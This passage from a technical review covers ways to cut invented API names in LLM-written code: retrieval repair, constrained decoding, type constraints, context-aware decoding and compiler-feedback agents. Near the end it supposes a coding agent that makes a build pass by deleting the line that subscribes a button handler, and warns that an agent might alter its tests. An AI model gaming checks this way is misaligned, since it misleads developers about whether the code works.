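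DeepGroundRepair, the researchers' own system, first prompts the model to list the functions it would use, then checks whether each one exists. It searches by keyword for names that exist and by meaning for names the model invented. For example, a search for the nonexistent `torch.nn.functional.add` found `torch.add`. The search results contained 62–79% of the PaddlePaddle functions needed, depending on the model. References to nonexistent PaddlePaddle names fell from 10.4 per ten programs without help to 3.3. An invented name can therefore be a good search query, as the first drafts in De-Hallucinator also showed.

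Most of the remaining failures came from parts of a network whose sizes didn't match. In one program, a layer set up for 25,088 numbers received 401,408. Python reported the line where the numbers arrived, but the mistake was in an earlier line that set the layer's size. The reported line was not the cause in 94% of the 120 failures the researchers examined. DeepGroundRepair traces the sizes back to the responsible line and shows them to the model. Without this information, the share of programs that ran fell by 21–40% in the two models tested.

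A Verse compiler error for `addEventListener` points to the call itself, so a simple retry should work better for that error than it did for these networks. The paper's results also concern only whether programs run. It reports "semantic consistency" of about 94–96% after repair, but this measure only checks that the number of lines of code stayed the same, so a repair could change what the network does and still count as consistent.

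### Removing impossible tokens

Constrained decoding prevents an invalid call while the model is writing. At each token, the software follows these steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
2. The software checks which tokens could still lead to valid code, given everything written so far.
3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%.
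4. It picks a token from those that remain, and the process repeats.

After `DoorBell.`, for example, the software removes the token `add` because no member of the button starts with `add`. If the model writes `Interacted`, only `WithEvent` can follow.

The next table continues the invented example and, for simplicity, treats each name as a single choice. Here the documentation multiplies the odds of `InteractedWithEvent` relative to each other option by 10.

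| Next name | No help | Documentation | Constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `addEventListener` | 90% | 82.6% | 0 | 0 |
| `OnClick` | 6% | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| `AddListener` | 2% | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| `InteractedWithEvent` | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 90.9% |
| `Disable` | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 5.5% |
| Other real members | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% | 3.6% |

The real members had a combined probability of only 2%, so rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 50. Documentation alone raises the right name to just 9%, because `addEventListener` started with a much higher probability. The constraint alone rules out `addEventListener` but leaves a 30% chance of `Disable`, which would switch the button off as soon as the game starts. Together they work much better than either alone, because the constraint rules out names that don't exist and the documentation helps the model choose among the rest.

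The list of permitted names can come from the documentation or from a language server, the program that supplies suggestions in a code editor. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes earlier systems that use language servers this way.

### Documentation and constraints for web APIs

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on calls to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Such a call needs a web address, a method such as GET or POST, and the right parameters. Most services publish a specification that lists all of these in a standard format, and the researchers wrote software that turns a specification into constraints. Their RAG system put the five most relevant entries from the same specification into the prompt.

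The paper tested 24 open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 395 synthetic tasks in JavaScript. In one version, the model had to choose the address and method, and in the other, the prompt gave both. The table shows the average percentage of correct calls. Figures marked "about" are based on the relative changes reported in the paper.

| Help given to the model | Model chooses the address | Address given |
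|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26 |
| RAG | 22 | about 25 |
| Constraints | 28 | 57 |
| Both | about 40 | about 49 |

These averages exclude models that produced no runnable code. Several models produced none without constraints but some with them, so the first column understates the benefit of constraints. The paper reports an average relative gain of 209% for that column.

Without help, 31% of the addresses the models chose did not exist. When the models were given the address, 39% of the calls contained an invented parameter. Constraints reduced both figures to zero, which they are guaranteed to do if the specification is complete and the software works. But when the model had to choose the address, most of the constrained calls were still wrong, because an address can exist and be wrong for the task.

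RAG also reduced invented names, but it led the models to add real parameters that the task didn't need. For example, every entry in Asana's specification includes an optional debugging parameter, `opt_pretty`, and the models often used it. This is why adding documentation to the constraints lowered the score when the address was already given. A documentation index for code generation should probably leave out such parameters unless a task needs them.

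On another 28 tasks taken from real projects, constraints raised the number of correct calls by 69% on average when the model chose the address, but 6 of 23 models did worse with them. Constrained code was also somewhat less likely to run. Maninger and colleagues recommend constraints "unconditionally" for web APIs, which seems too strong given these exceptions. Their prototype also cut one model's speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although they point to other implementations that add almost no delay.

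### When the constraint forbids correct code

A constraint can cover types as well as names. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for part of TypeScript that rejects a token if no correctly typed program could follow from it. In one example, the checker corrected a habit from Python, a dominant language, in the middle of a line. Gemma 2 2B was translating a Python program into TypeScript and began to write `s.split()`, which is valid in Python but lacks an argument that TypeScript requires. The checker rejected the closing bracket, and the model wrote `s.split(' ')` instead.

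Across six models, the checker reduced compiler errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Checking syntax alone could have removed fewer than a tenth of these errors, because nearly all of them involved types. But the number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% when the models wrote code from a description. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Generation took 39–52% longer on average.

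*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on the same six models and got the opposite result. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without the checker and 72.3% with it. The other models also did worse with it in nearly every test. The researchers ran each test ten times at three temperatures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Programs that ran out of time or tokens account for at most 3.5 points of Qwen's 10-point drop.

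They trace the problem to correct code that the checker doesn't support. In one task, a model without constraints called `isPalindrome`, which it defined later in the file. The checker doesn't allow such calls, so with the checker on, the model got as far as `is` and completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The result compiled but gave wrong answers. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

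The same restriction would prevent the model from writing the correct Verse program, because that program defines `OnFirstPress` below the line that subscribes it. The software would have to allow new names there and let the compiler check them afterwards.

Constraints worked better when they covered a language completely. Biagiola and colleagues showed this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With constraints, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected file rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B, and it stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B. When the researchers forbade just the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

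The two TypeScript studies leave it unclear whether type constraints help on balance. For a language such as Verse, it seems safer to constrain only the names after a dot, which the digests list completely, and to leave the rest of the program unconstrained. The TOML results suggest that constraints help strong models less, although TOML would have been more familiar to all of these models than Verse.

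### Amplifying the documentation's effect

Context-aware decoding changes the model's probabilities without forbidding anything. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, have the model predict each token twice, once with the documentation in the prompt and once without it. They then exaggerate the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with documentation − α × score without documentation

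The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α controls the size of the adjustment. When α is 0, the model behaves as usual. In terms of the odds equation, the adjustment raises K to a higher power:

adjusted odds = odds without documentation × K^(1 + α)

In the earlier example, the wrong call led by 6.9 nats and a documentation page contributed 5 nats toward the right one. Setting α to 0.5 raises the page's contribution to 7.5 nats and the right call's probability from 13% to about 65%. Setting α to 1 raises them to 10 nats and about 96%. If a page has no effect on a choice, K is 1 and the adjustment doesn't change that.

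Shi and colleagues tested the method on summarization and question answering. In one test, they replaced the answer in a document with a false one and checked whether the model followed the document. LLaMA 30B did so 9.6% of the time without the method and 37.7% of the time with it (α = 1). In the OPT family, larger models gained more on this test, which fits the view that they rely more on what they learned in training.

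No published work appears to test the method on code. One risk is that it amplifies whatever the prompt's documentation makes more likely, including an outdated name, the wrong function from a poor search or an unneeded `opt_pretty`. It also roughly doubles the computation for each token. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes later versions that adjust the method's strength at each token, for example according to how much the two predictions differ. These might suit code, where most tokens don't depend on the documentation.

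Activation steering, context-aware decoding and constrained decoding all need more access to the model than most commercial providers give. Constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Some providers have built constraints for JSON into their own services, but a customer usually can't add a list of Verse names.

### Whether agents with compilers make the problem minor

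Letting a coding agent run a compiler requires none of this access and works with the strongest models. In the Rust experiment with recently changed functions, compiler feedback eliminated most of Claude Opus 4.8's failures to compile. Agents connected to the Fortnite editor get similar feedback on their Verse code. In a language with a strict compiler, an invented call now probably takes some time and money to fix but rarely remains in the finished program.

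How often retries succeed affects both the number of attempts and the number of programs left broken. Suppose that 40% of first drafts fail and that each retry repairs 60% of the programs still failing. With up to three retries, the agent makes 1.6 attempts per task on average, and 2.6% of the programs still fail. If each retry repairs only 20%, the average is about 2 attempts, and 20% still fail. The second case takes about a fifth more attempts but leaves eight times as many broken programs. Better error messages and documentation may therefore matter more than a higher limit on retries.

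In the neural-network experiment, allowing one retry roughly doubled the average number of tokens the models wrote per TensorFlow task, from 830 to 1,600. DeepGroundRepair used about 1,190 and produced more programs that ran. A few extra seconds hardly matter to a developer waiting for one answer, but preventing the error can be worth the engineering work for a company that generates thousands of programs a day with a small model.

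First drafts in rarer languages fail often enough for this to matter. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 40–60% of every model's OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile. The models tested, such as o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones probably do better. Both languages have strict compilers, so an agent would at least find out about these errors.

A compiler can't detect that a valid program does the wrong thing, and an agent that stops when the build succeeds may produce more of these programs. For example, it could remove an error about the type of a button's event handler by deleting the line that subscribes the handler. The program would then compile, but the button would do nothing. The agent's code should therefore have to pass a test as well as compile, and someone should check that the agent hasn't changed the test.

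Relying on agents is hardest to justify where the tools are poor. In JavaScript or Python, a call to an invented method may cause no error until the program reaches that line. A company's private language may have no type checker, or a compiler that reports only that something went wrong. Some programs run only on a particular device or inside a game session, which makes every test slow. In these settings, an API lookup may be the only automatic check before the program runs. It needs only an accurate list of names, which a team can often extract from the library's source code.
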